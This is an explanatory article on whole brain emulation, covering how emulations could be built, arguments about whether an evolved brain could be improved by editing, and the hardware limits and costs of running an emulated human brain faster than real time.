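# How far emulated human brains could be improved without becoming something else

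## What a brain emulation is, and what improving one could mean

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the parts of a particular brain and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a human would remember what the person remembered, hold the same opinions and make the same mistakes. Nobody has made one, though neuroscientists have built partial models of worms, fish and flies. Researchers in several fields have argued about what would follow if a human brain were ever emulated.

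A brain emulation is a program, so people could run it on faster machines and edit it. The emulated person might then think faster than the original, remember more or, with enough editing, reason in ways no human has. It is unclear how far such changes could go before the mind broke down, stopped improving, or was no longer that person or even a human mind. No human brain has been emulated, so the answers have to come from experiments on ordinary brains and simple models, and from calculation, analogy and argument.

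The word "emulation" comes from computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrast it with simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes. A brain in state x(t) at time t, with inputs I, follows some rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the brain if the same inputs give the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f when each program state is paired with exactly one brain state. This definition is too strict for brains, which are probably chaotic, so tiny differences would grow and no copy would track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the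 brain's own noise and that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. The distinction also matters for improvement, because the language model has no emulated neurons to adjust.

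### How one would be made

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron adds up the signals it receives and, if the total passes a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) across a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that determine its effect. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. A working brain keeps the two in rough balance. Too much excitation can cause a seizure, and too much inhibition makes activity die out. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin act more slowly and widely, changing how whole populations of neurons respond, and many psychiatric drugs work on these systems. Synapses also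 strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, which is called plasticity. An emulation without plasticity could not learn anything lasting.

To copy all this, researchers would first record neurons at work in living brains. After death, they would fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace every fibre from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a complete diagram of which neuron connects to which. Electron microscopes show shape much better than chemistry, so the diagram would contain little information about receptor types or the ion channels that make one cell more excitable than another. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it keeps chemical labels in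 place.

Next, modellers write equations for each type of cell. The simplest model neurons accumulate input, leak some of it away, and fire at a threshold. Detailed ones divide the cell into compartments and track the channels in each. The numbers in these equations are called parameters. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a single detailed neuron has about 50,000 of them. Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, at least virtual ones, because brains work in a loop with senses, muscles and hormones.

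### Copying without understanding

The roadmap's central claim is that none of this requires a theory of how the whole brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that it would be enough to have a complete database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Their example is rhythms that synchronise distant neurons. If such rhythms help the brain bind the features of an object into one percept, a correct model of the neurons would produce them even if the modellers didn't know about them.

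Sandberg and Bostrom state limits to this claim. Modellers need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test whether the copy works. The approach also depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the fine structure matters only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce a program's behaviour without modelling currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids lack it. If brains lack it too, emulation at any practical level of detail fails. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that include the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. That poll was informal, and the question remains one of the field's central unresolved problems, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

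If the claim is right, the first emulation could work without anyone being able to explain how. This condition, called opacity, could make the emulation harder to improve.

### Where the field stands

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons with later results.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synapse level | Share of neurons recorded at once | What models do |
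| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About 50% | Crawl in a virtual body, often inaccurately |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, tracing under way as of 2025 | About 80%, at slow frame rates | Swim in response to what they see |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for one female brain and one male nervous system | About 1% | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
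| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 1–2% | Run parts of the brain with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Close to 0% | Run at full neuron count with guessed wiring |

The newest map came out in September 2026. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) estimates that it took 44 years of human labour. At that rate per neuron, a human brain would take roughly 23 million person-years, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Automation is quickly reducing this number. Schons calculates that a recent Google tool makes proofreading about 84 times faster than a 2023 estimate for the mouse assumed.

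In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the finished map of the fly brain's wiring to build a model of the whole brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains that the team took the connections and the number of synapses from the map, and used machine-learning predictions of each neuron's transmitter. They gave every neuron the same values for everything else, including firing thresholds and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread over several synapses to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then used light to activate the cells the model had picked out in living flies, and some of the predictions held while others failed. This is impressive for such a simple model, but it tests only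 a few reflexes, and Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed what it called an upload, a virtual fly that walked, groomed, turned towards a smell and ate. As Троицкий вариант — Наука points out, its behaviour came partly from measured wiring and partly from what engineers had built around it. The wiring map does not record how strong the signal is at each contact between neurons, how these contacts change with learning, or what a dose of a neuromodulator would do.

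The same gap is wider in larger models. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan built it from databases of cell types and connections, because nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex. A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, which matches a human brain in neuron count but in little else. The simulation ran far slower than real time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which is five to ten times too few according to Schons.

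Schons argues from cases like these that computing is no longer the main obstacle. A 1980s chip could have run a worm's 302 neurons, but there is still no convincing emulation of one. Modellers lack the data to set the parameters. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and connectomes with the needed chemical labels hardly exist. Connectomes should get easier to make, because dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as necessary. Recording from a living mammal's whole brain is physically limited, so Zanichelli and colleagues hope to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Some evidence for this comes from mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Schons still calls the general approach speculative.

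The shortage of data makes the effects of an improvement harder to predict. Several incompatible parameter settings often fit the same passive recordings, so two emulations could behave alike in ordinary life but respond quite differently when somebody changed the strength of a receptor. A copy good enough to pass for the original might still be a poor guide to what a change would do, which is one reason Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that deliberately disturb a brain as well as recordings of it.

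Allen Institute staff reported in May 2026 that scientists expected full fish and fly emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. These are expert guesses about a field that has not yet completed any emulation. Some groups are trying other routes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though it is unclear whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained that way could match a brain's activity without sharing its mechanism, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

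### What software access adds

A doctor treating a living brain can observe very little of it. An implanted chip records from around a thousand neurons. A drug spreads through the blood and acts on every receptor it fits. If the treatment goes badly, there is no saved copy of the brain to restore.

Somebody with full access to an emulation could read the state of every modelled neuron and synapse at any moment. They could change any parameter, in one cell or in every cell of a type, for any length of time. They could pause the emulation, or save its whole state before a change and restore it afterwards, though restoring would also erase whatever the emulation had lived through since the save. They could also copy it, which may be the most useful of these powers for research. A researcher could make a change in one of two identical copies and leave the other alone. If both copies then had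 the same surroundings and received the same random numbers wherever the model includes noise, every later difference between them would result from the change. Drug trials can't isolate the effect of a treatment this precisely, because no two patients start out the same.

These powers follow from the emulation being software, so they are about as certain as anything in this subject, but they apply only to what the model includes. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail, a network of spiking neurons has firing properties and synaptic states but no ion channels, the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane. To simulate a drug that blocks one of those channels, someone would have to guess its net effect. Being able to read a state also doesn't mean understanding it. For example, a complete record of somebody's synapses would not show which ones to strengthen to make that person better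 at chemistry.

### Kinds of improvement, and ways to become something else

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could outperform humans, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The same division works for small advantages, although Bostrom had enormous ones in mind.

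Running an emulation on faster hardware is an improvement in speed, and making copies that work together is an improvement in number. Most of the other routes would improve quality: tuning parameters as drugs tune a brain, adding memory or neurons, and redesigning the brain's organisation after working out how it functions. Searching among altered copies is also an improvement in quality, since it uses many copies to find one better mind. Some cases are marginal, such as a modest increase in memory, which might give a person little that a notebook and some patience would not. Recursive improvement, in which each gain makes the next easier to find, could involve all three kinds.

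Running an emulation faster or making more copies of it requires only a working emulation, enough hardware and some way to organise the copies. Improving the quality of its thinking also requires someone to work out, or stumble on, a change that helps, which is hard because the emulation's workings are opaque. A thousand fast copies of a mediocre mathematician would do a lot of mathematics, but they would all start with the same blind spots.

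An improved emulation could become something else in three senses. It would be a different person if too little of the original's memory, intentions, beliefs and character carried over. It would no longer be a human mind if it worked too differently from any human brain. It could also come to have different values, even with every memory intact. An emulation could already be something else in any of these senses before anyone tried to improve it. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier instalment of the same guide, Bostrom allowed that a low-fidelity copy might do some human tasks well but be alien in other respects.

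## Why an evolved brain is hard to redesign

Engineers could copy an emulation perfectly and still not know how to make it think better. The pessimistic case builds on this by arguing that the brain is unusually hard to understand, and that trial and error would find few improvements because evolution has been testing changes to brains for hundreds of millions of years. The argument from evolution is much weaker for an emulation than for a living brain, so the pessimistic case depends mainly on how hard the brain is to understand.

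### Copying a system and changing it

Cortese (2013) points out in *Is Price-Performance the Wrong Measure for a Coming Intelligence-Explosion?* that people could reproduce an unfamiliar machine by copying the arrangement of its components. But to change it, they would need a model of the whole machine to predict how altering one component would affect the rest. Cortese uses "blind replication" to mean copying a system while understanding only its small parts. He concludes that blind replication rules out any significant modification, since nobody could translate an aim such as "reason better" into a list of edits.

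The economist Robin Hanson, who has written extensively about a society of emulations, relies on the first half of this asymmetry, as the Oxford roadmap does. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulating a brain would be like making a new computer imitate an old one so that it can run the old software. This process leaves the software itself unchanged.

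Cortese's conclusion is too strong, and he partly takes it back when he says that an emulated person could make a copy, alter it and see what happened. Medicine has often advanced this way. In the early 1950s doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, lifted their patients' moods, and it became one of the first antidepressants although nobody had a good theory of depression.

People can change a system they don't understand, but they can't plan the change. This is mainly a problem when several edits have to be made together. A thousand candidate edits can be tested singly in a thousand experiments, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them at once. Cortese similarly expects that denser synapses or a wider range of neurotransmitters might be much easier to add than an ability no brain has ever had, because the first two changes require only a model of neurons. But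 predicting how a neuron would behave with more synapses wouldn't be enough to predict how the person would behave.

### A program without its source code

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a thread on a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2016) expects that it would be very hard to extract a generic brain from a set of scanned ones. Hanson compares the task to extracting a generic financial system from dozens of financial programs written decades ago. The programs all do similar jobs, but they are "spaghetti code", too tangled to follow, and only their object code survives. Object code is the instructions that a processor runs. A compiler produces it from source code, in which programmers name functions and explain the odd parts in comments, and the comments are lost in the process.

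This is why Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", at least while brains remain poorly understood. That limit still allows many tweaks. In his forecast, wages fall almost to the cost of running an emulation once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. He doesn't derive the number of tweaks. He chooses parameter values because they seem likely or because they are simple to work with, and he seems to have chosen this one for simplicity.

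The total effect of a thousand tweaks depends on how they combine. If each raised a worker's output by 0.1% and the gains multiplied, output would rise by a factor of 2.7. At 1% each, it would rise by a factor of about 21,000, which is hard to believe of a mind that nobody has reorganised. Real tweaks would presumably have smaller effects, overlap, or interfere with one another.

Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* uses two ideas from software engineering to compare how people write code with how evolution built brains. Modularity means limiting the dependencies between parts, so that a change in one forces few changes in the others. Abstraction means replacing many similar routines with one general routine.

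When programmers need something new and can't find old code to adapt, they write new code. Memory is plentiful, so it hardly matters if the new code repeats what other code does, and careful programmers connect it to the rest as loosely as they can. The resulting software is modular but not very well organised. After years of patches it becomes fragile, and people usually rewrite it from scratch.

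Evolution could never start from scratch. A brain doesn't separate its program from its hardware, so a new routine needs new tissue, which takes up space and burns energy. To add a routine, evolution had to grow more brain, delete something old, or organise what was already there more compactly. Hanson thinks that ages of this compact reorganising produced code that is far better integrated than anything people write, with general routines that serve many purposes. That integration also makes the code hard to take apart.

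Suppose one circuit keeps track of order in speech, in planning and in reaching for a cup. Retuning it to improve speech would also alter planning and reaching. A better setting might help with all three, and Hanson notes that abstraction lets each effort at modification achieve more. But the existing setting is probably already a compromise among the circuit's uses, and whoever retunes it may not know them all.

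The theory would explain why brains are so general and why they tolerate damage, but Hanson devised it with these facts in view, so they can't also serve as tests of it. Damage tolerance even fits the theory badly. He suggests that brains survive local damage partly through redundancy, but a long struggle for space should have removed redundancy. He also proposes a separate test: if he is right, code written by other programs should be more modular than code written by people, but worse organised and quicker to decay. A commenter on his post replied that programmers already know this, and that they regenerate such code whenever the specification changes and rarely edit it by hand. This mildly supports the idea that a writer's constraints shape the code, but it concerns software rather than brains.

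Hanson's descriptions of the brain are also in tension. He likens it to spaghetti code in the interview and on the mailing list, but calls it unusually well organised in the essay. Both descriptions imply that it would be hard to change one thing at a time, but they differ on what study could achieve. Working out one part of spaghetti code reveals little about the next, whereas the first general routine in a highly abstracted program might take decades to decipher but would then explain many abilities at once. The essay's description therefore offers more hope of eventually redesigning a brain.

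### What evolution has already tried

People who can't plan improvements can still look for lucky ones, but *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gives a reason to expect few. The law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, is that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."

Simple mutations keep turning up. If one of them had made people much smarter without doing harm, its carriers would have had more surviving children and everybody would have it by now. Since nobody does, either no such mutation exists or it does some harm that outweighed the benefit. A drug or a parameter change with the same effect would probably do the same harm. Yudkowsky describes the brain as being at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse even if some large set of changes would make it better. He treats this argument as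 an engineer's rule of thumb, which people can get around, though not by accident.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns the idea into a question about any proposed enhancement: if it is so good, why haven't humans already evolved it? The paper calls this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who can't answer it should suspect a hidden drawback. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), mentions the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Even if there is a good answer, the enhancement could still fail for other reasons.

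According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, longer than the 200,000 they take as the minimum span over which humans adapted to their ancestral conditions. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a mutation that raises fitness by 10% would need only about 2,300 years. Large, simple gains have therefore had plenty of time to spread, but small ones may still be spreading. This makes Algernon's law a reasonable argument against a single pill or parameter that makes a genius, but a much weaker one against Hanson's thousand tweaks.

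The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that the heuristic assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues answer that its purpose is to find where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution merely produces too many false alarms. That is a fair defence for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe something. It is less reassuring when the question is how far a mind could be improved, because false alarms all lower the estimate.

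### How an emulation gets round the challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution hasn't already made a a given improvement. Trade-offs may have changed since humans evolved, people may want something that evolution didn't select for, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. They were writing about biomedical enhancement, but all three explanations could apply more broadly to an emulation than to a living person.

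The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (60% in newborns). Food was often scarce, so a brain that needed more energy was dangerous. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, and a longer period of growth after birth would have been risky. An emulation has none of these problems. Its neurons need computing time instead of food, and it has no skull to limit its size. These changed trade-offs would permit improvements that evolution could have made but whose drawbacks were too great, such as more neurons, more activity in the existing ones, or a longer period of growth.

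This explains why evolution stopped where it did, but it doesn't show that going further would help. Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.4 in the 2021 paper and 0.33 in the 2008 chapter, so it statistically accounts for only 11 to 16% of the variation in ability. The correlation also comes from people whose brains grew to their size naturally, so it is weak evidence of what adding neurons to an adult brain would do.

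Moving a brain onto a computer wouldn't by itself relax the old trade-offs either. A faithful emulation would get tired whenever the original would have, until somebody found the cause in the model and changed it. An emulation could safely stop sleeping if sleep only saved energy, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that sleep has other, poorly understood functions, which cheap electricity wouldn't replace.

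The demands on minds have changed too. Early humans had to watch for predators but never had to concentrate on abstract work such as spreadsheets. Bostrom and colleagues suggest shifting the balance towards focused attention, as stimulants such as methylphenidate already do, or giving more of the cortex to abstract symbols and less to smell or navigation. In an emulation, shifting attention would be a small adjustment, but reallocating cortex would be a redesign. Yudkowsky's proposals involve the same kind of trade-off, with extra neurons for one ability and losses elsewhere. A living person would be stuck with those losses, whereas an emulated person could keep an unaltered copy and give the altered copy work that suited it, though the altered copy would still have to live with the losses.

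Another group of changes, mostly to moods and motives, is possible because people's values differ from what evolution favored. People get used to good fortune quickly, presumably because contented ancestors became complacent. More compassionate ancestors might have spared enemies who later came back. Yudkowsky adds boredom and limited willpower, which may exist because spending decades on one problem doesn't help a person pass on genes. In each case, someone can identify the evolutionary disadvantage of the change and decide to accept it. Hanson told Horgan that an emulation would also inherit desires that were no longer useful to it. Drugs already shift moods in living brains, so small adjustments might be enough for these changes. The difference in values offers little help with improving intelligence or memory, however, because evolution favored much the same things there as people do.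 Changing a mind's motives may also make it a more capable worker but less like the original person.

The third answer, that evolution couldn't build the feature, leaves the most room for redesign. Neurons can't grow into silicon chips, so the brain's lack of a built-in calculator is no argument against connecting one. Bostrom and colleagues add that if evolution could have reached the same result another way, its failure to do so still needs explaining.

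Evolution also has to work through genes, and one gene often has several effects. The ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Bostrom and colleagues suggest adding the variant early in life and silencing it later. In an emulation, limiting a change to a certain time or place would be an ordinary edit. Someone could strengthen a type of receptor in only one region, or only during working hours. They could try to give an emulation the enhanced memory of a Doogie mouse without altering the pain circuits. Many changes that evolution selected against because of their effects elsewhere would be worth reconsidering, provided someone could tell which cells to exclude.

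Finally, evolution can get stuck with a design when small changes would make it worse. A smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so natural selection may be unable to shrink the organ away even if people would be better off without it. A surgeon can just remove it. Yudkowsky hopes engineers could similarly redesign the brain by combining changes that would each do harm alone but compensate for one another. But the engineers would have to know which changes to combine, which is much harder than removing an appendix, because so little else depends on the appendix. Yudkowsky's later essay *Growing Up is Hard* returns to the danger of upsetting a finely balanced brain.

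### Hanson and Smigrodzki on whether brains are modular

How much anyone could do with these openings depends on how tangled the brain is. Hanson argued about this in 2016 with Rafal Smigrodzki, another contributor to the mailing list. In March Hanson wrote that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take a very long time to figure out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the midbrain and the structures below it are this tangled, but he thought the cortex was highly modular and probably ran one fairly uniform learning procedure. On this view, most of the complexity in an adult's cortex comes from experience. He compared it to AlphaGo, a Go program whose learning algorithm takes far less space to describe than the network it produced. Hanson conceded, in a reply that Smigrodzki quotes, that some parts may be simple.

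In June Smigrodzki went further, telling Hanson that old financial programs come in many languages, whereas human brains differ only slightly from one another and whole scientific disciplines exist to describe them. He also cited brain–machine interfaces, with which researchers had used a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb. He expected emulations to be able to keep their important memories and clear out accumulated clutter. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, whether a few principles would suffice without masses of implementation detail, or whether all the parts use the same "language". Programmers have had limited success rejuvenating old software, and he expected ageing minds to be no easier to rejuvenate.

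The interface example proves less than Smigrodzki wanted. It shows that engineers can tap signals near the brain's output and do something crude but useful with them, but not that they can reach into the middle of a chain of reasoning and improve it. Hanson had no reason to deny the first point, since he told Horgan that people have already built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with brains.

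Hanson mostly shows that Smigrodzki hasn't proved his case. Hanson's own comparison of the brain to object code is also unproven, because nobody has measured whether they are alike in the way that matters. Hanson and Smigrodzki also use "modular" differently. Smigrodzki means that different regions do different jobs, which is largely true, while Hanson means that people could change one part without having to change others. A brain could be modular in the first sense but not the second if each region had adapted over a lifetime to the quirks of its neighbours.

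Plasticity could help with that, though neither of them gives it much weight. When programmers change one part of a financial program, the other parts don't adjust, but the other parts of a brain often do. People with cochlear implants receive a crude electrical version of sound, and many learn over months to understand speech through it. An emulated brain might adjust to some changes in the same way, without anyone having to work out what else needs to change.

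Smigrodzki's best argument is about learning. The genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so there must be a comparatively short recipe that builds a brain and lets it learn. But a 100-megabyte recipe would still fill about 50,000 pages if it were text. The comparison with AlphaGo only partly supports him. Engineers who understand AlphaGo's learning algorithm can improve it and train a new player, but that understanding doesn't tell them how to edit the finished network by hand. Similarly, knowing the brain's recipe might let people grow a better generic mind from infancy, which is roughly what Smigrodzki meant. It would do much less for an adult emulation, because its memories and skills are in the structure built by learning.

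Experiments on small brains could partly settle how hard an evolved brain is to redesign. With a good emulation of a fly, researchers could change one region and count how many others they had to retune before the fly behaved normally again. They could repeat the experiment with plasticity switched off to see how much of the repair the brain did itself.

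## Running an emulation faster than real time

Running an emulation faster leaves its program unchanged, so it doesn't require the understanding of the brain that a redesign would. The speed factor is subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, divided by the time that passes outside. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation would live through 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, in one outside hour. The maximum speed factor depends mostly on computer hardware.

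### What limits the speed

Brain simulations usually advance in small steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in each step. Every processor core updates its own neurons and records which ones have spiked. The cores pack these spikes into messages and exchange them. Each core then looks up the synapses of every neuron that spiked and adds their strengths to the inputs of the receiving neurons. In the paper's program, no core can start the next step until the others have finished the current one.

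An emulation running in real time has to finish each step within 100 microseconds. At s times real time, it has 100/s microseconds per step, which is 10 microseconds at 10 times real time and 0.1 microseconds at 1,000 times.

The arithmetic is the easiest part to speed up, because different cores can update different neurons at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest spiking neuron model takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, and that one with explicit ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Looking up synapses is harder to speed up because the data for any one spike are scattered through memory, so cores spend much of their time waiting for a few bytes to arrive. Peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over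 two decades, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000 times for arithmetic, 110 times for memory and 29 times for links.

Adding hardware doesn't by itself remove the communication problem. With more chips, each has less work to do, but messages take no less time to travel and there are more chips to synchronize. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hop across its supercomputer's network takes 1.07 microseconds, which is already longer than a whole step at a speed factor of 100. The messages also average only 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed.

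An emulation doesn't have to deliver every spike immediately, because spikes take time to travel along fibres in the brain. In the CerebroSim model, a spike arrives on average about 76 steps after it was sent. The software uses this delay to bundle messages and send them while the cores are doing other work. A machine that kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip would only have to deliver the short-distance messages quickly.

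An emulation can also run faster by calculating a synapse's state only when a spike reaches it, since most neurons are silent most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven method could cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. It helps less when many neurons fire at once, and it works poorly for detailed neurons whose voltages change continuously. It does not reduce the memory needed to store the synapses.

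### Measured speeds

The best speed records are for simulations of a small piece of cortex. In 2014, researchers published a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model became a standard test for brain-simulation hardware. At first, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. The table gives later results as speed factors, where a value below 1 means slower than real time.

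| Year | Hardware | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 ordinary computing nodes | 0.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with better software | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 ordinary computing nodes | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 1 graphics card | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure | 20 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 |

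Schöfmann and colleagues set the 2026 record with chips that have a small, fast memory beside each of their 1,472 cores. When they doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed factor fell to 15.6 at best. Updating the neurons had been the smallest part of the work, so splitting it among more chips saved little time, and spikes now had to travel between more chips. Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers would like a speed factor of 100, which nobody has reached with this model.

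The model's synapses also don't change with learning, and the accuracy test is lenient. Senk and colleagues report that the measured correlations between neurons stay the same if each synapse's strength is replaced with the average for its type. A program could therefore pass the test after losing the differences between synapses of the same type, which presumably hold much of a person's memory.

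Analogue hardware can go faster by giving up flexibility. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg, has physical circuits that behave like neurons, and its designers built it to run about 1,000 times faster than biology. But each of its neuron circuits accepts only 256 synapses, while neurons in the cortical model have 3,880 on average. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the whole model would need more than 2,000 of these chips. The chip makes a factor of 1,000 look physically reasonable for small circuits, but it is weak evidence about whether a large network could run that fast.

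Simulations of human size are much slower or have no published speed. The Fudan model of 86 billion neurons took about two minutes to simulate one second on some 14,000 graphics chips. CerebroSim has the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. Feng and colleagues report that the main calculation took a little under 50 minutes, but not how much brain activity it covered, so readers can't work out its speed factor. It sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' peak, as one would expect if memory and communication limit the speed much more than arithmetic does.

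CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that an emulation couldn't. Its synapses are random and never change, so the program can throw them away and regenerate them from a short seed whenever a spike arrives. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulated person's synapses would be the result of that person's life, so the computer would have to store them.

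### What speed would cost

Hanson expects much higher speeds than any of these, with a typical emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human. He thinks the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If he is right, an hour of subjective time would cost the same at any speed in that range, and an employer could run either one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand copies at human speed for the same money.

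Physics seems to allow an emulation to run faster than real time. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that a brain-sized device could in principle think a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, a subjective year would take 31 seconds. This argument shows that no known physical law forbids such a machine, but not that anyone could build one.

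Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed implies that doubling the number of chips would double the speed. CerebroSim comes close to this over part of its range. Its whole-brain model ran 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. But when Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 9,216 nodes to 18,432 raised the speed by only about 50%, because computation no longer took long enough to overlap fully with communication. Doubling the chips slowed the small cortical model down. The rule therefore seems to hold while every chip has plenty of work, and to fail once messages take up most of each step. Hanson assumes specialised hardware that doesn't exist yet, so these results don't refute him, but they don't support a speedup of 1,000 times for anything the size of a human brain.

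Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The cortical model uses 7 bytes per synapse to store its strength, delay and target, so 100 trillion synapses would fill nearly 9,000 H100s. Synapses that learn need extra numbers to track their recent activity, and at 32 bytes each they would fill 40,000. As a rough estimate, just holding one emulation in memory would therefore take 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

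Suppose the fleet has 20,000 chips, which would require compact synapses, and that each neuron has five compartments, each taking about 700 operations per millisecond. Updating 86 billion such neurons in real time takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. An H100 can do about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second on this kind of irregular work, so the whole fleet could update the neurons at most nine times faster than real time, with no capacity left for synapses or messages. That rules out a speed factor of 10, but about 5 might be achievable if the communication went well. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the fleet would cost $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour at a factor of 5.

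These figures are broadly consistent with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that emulating a human brain at this level of detail would need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time. Their comparison of arithmetic is more generous than the one above because it uses peak speeds that the chips reach only when multiplying large, dense matrices. Their estimates also leave out long-term plasticity. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. But the largest uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. The Oxford roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and near the top of that range no existing computer could come close to real time.

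The calculation also suggests that Hanson's rule could fail at low speeds. The memory has to hold the whole brain at any speed, so on such a fleet an emulation at half speed would cost as much per outside hour as one at full speed. Operators could avoid this by having several emulations take turns on the fast chips and keeping the waiting ones in cheaper storage, but each turn would have to be long enough to justify copying petabytes in and out.

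### Fast thinking in a slow world

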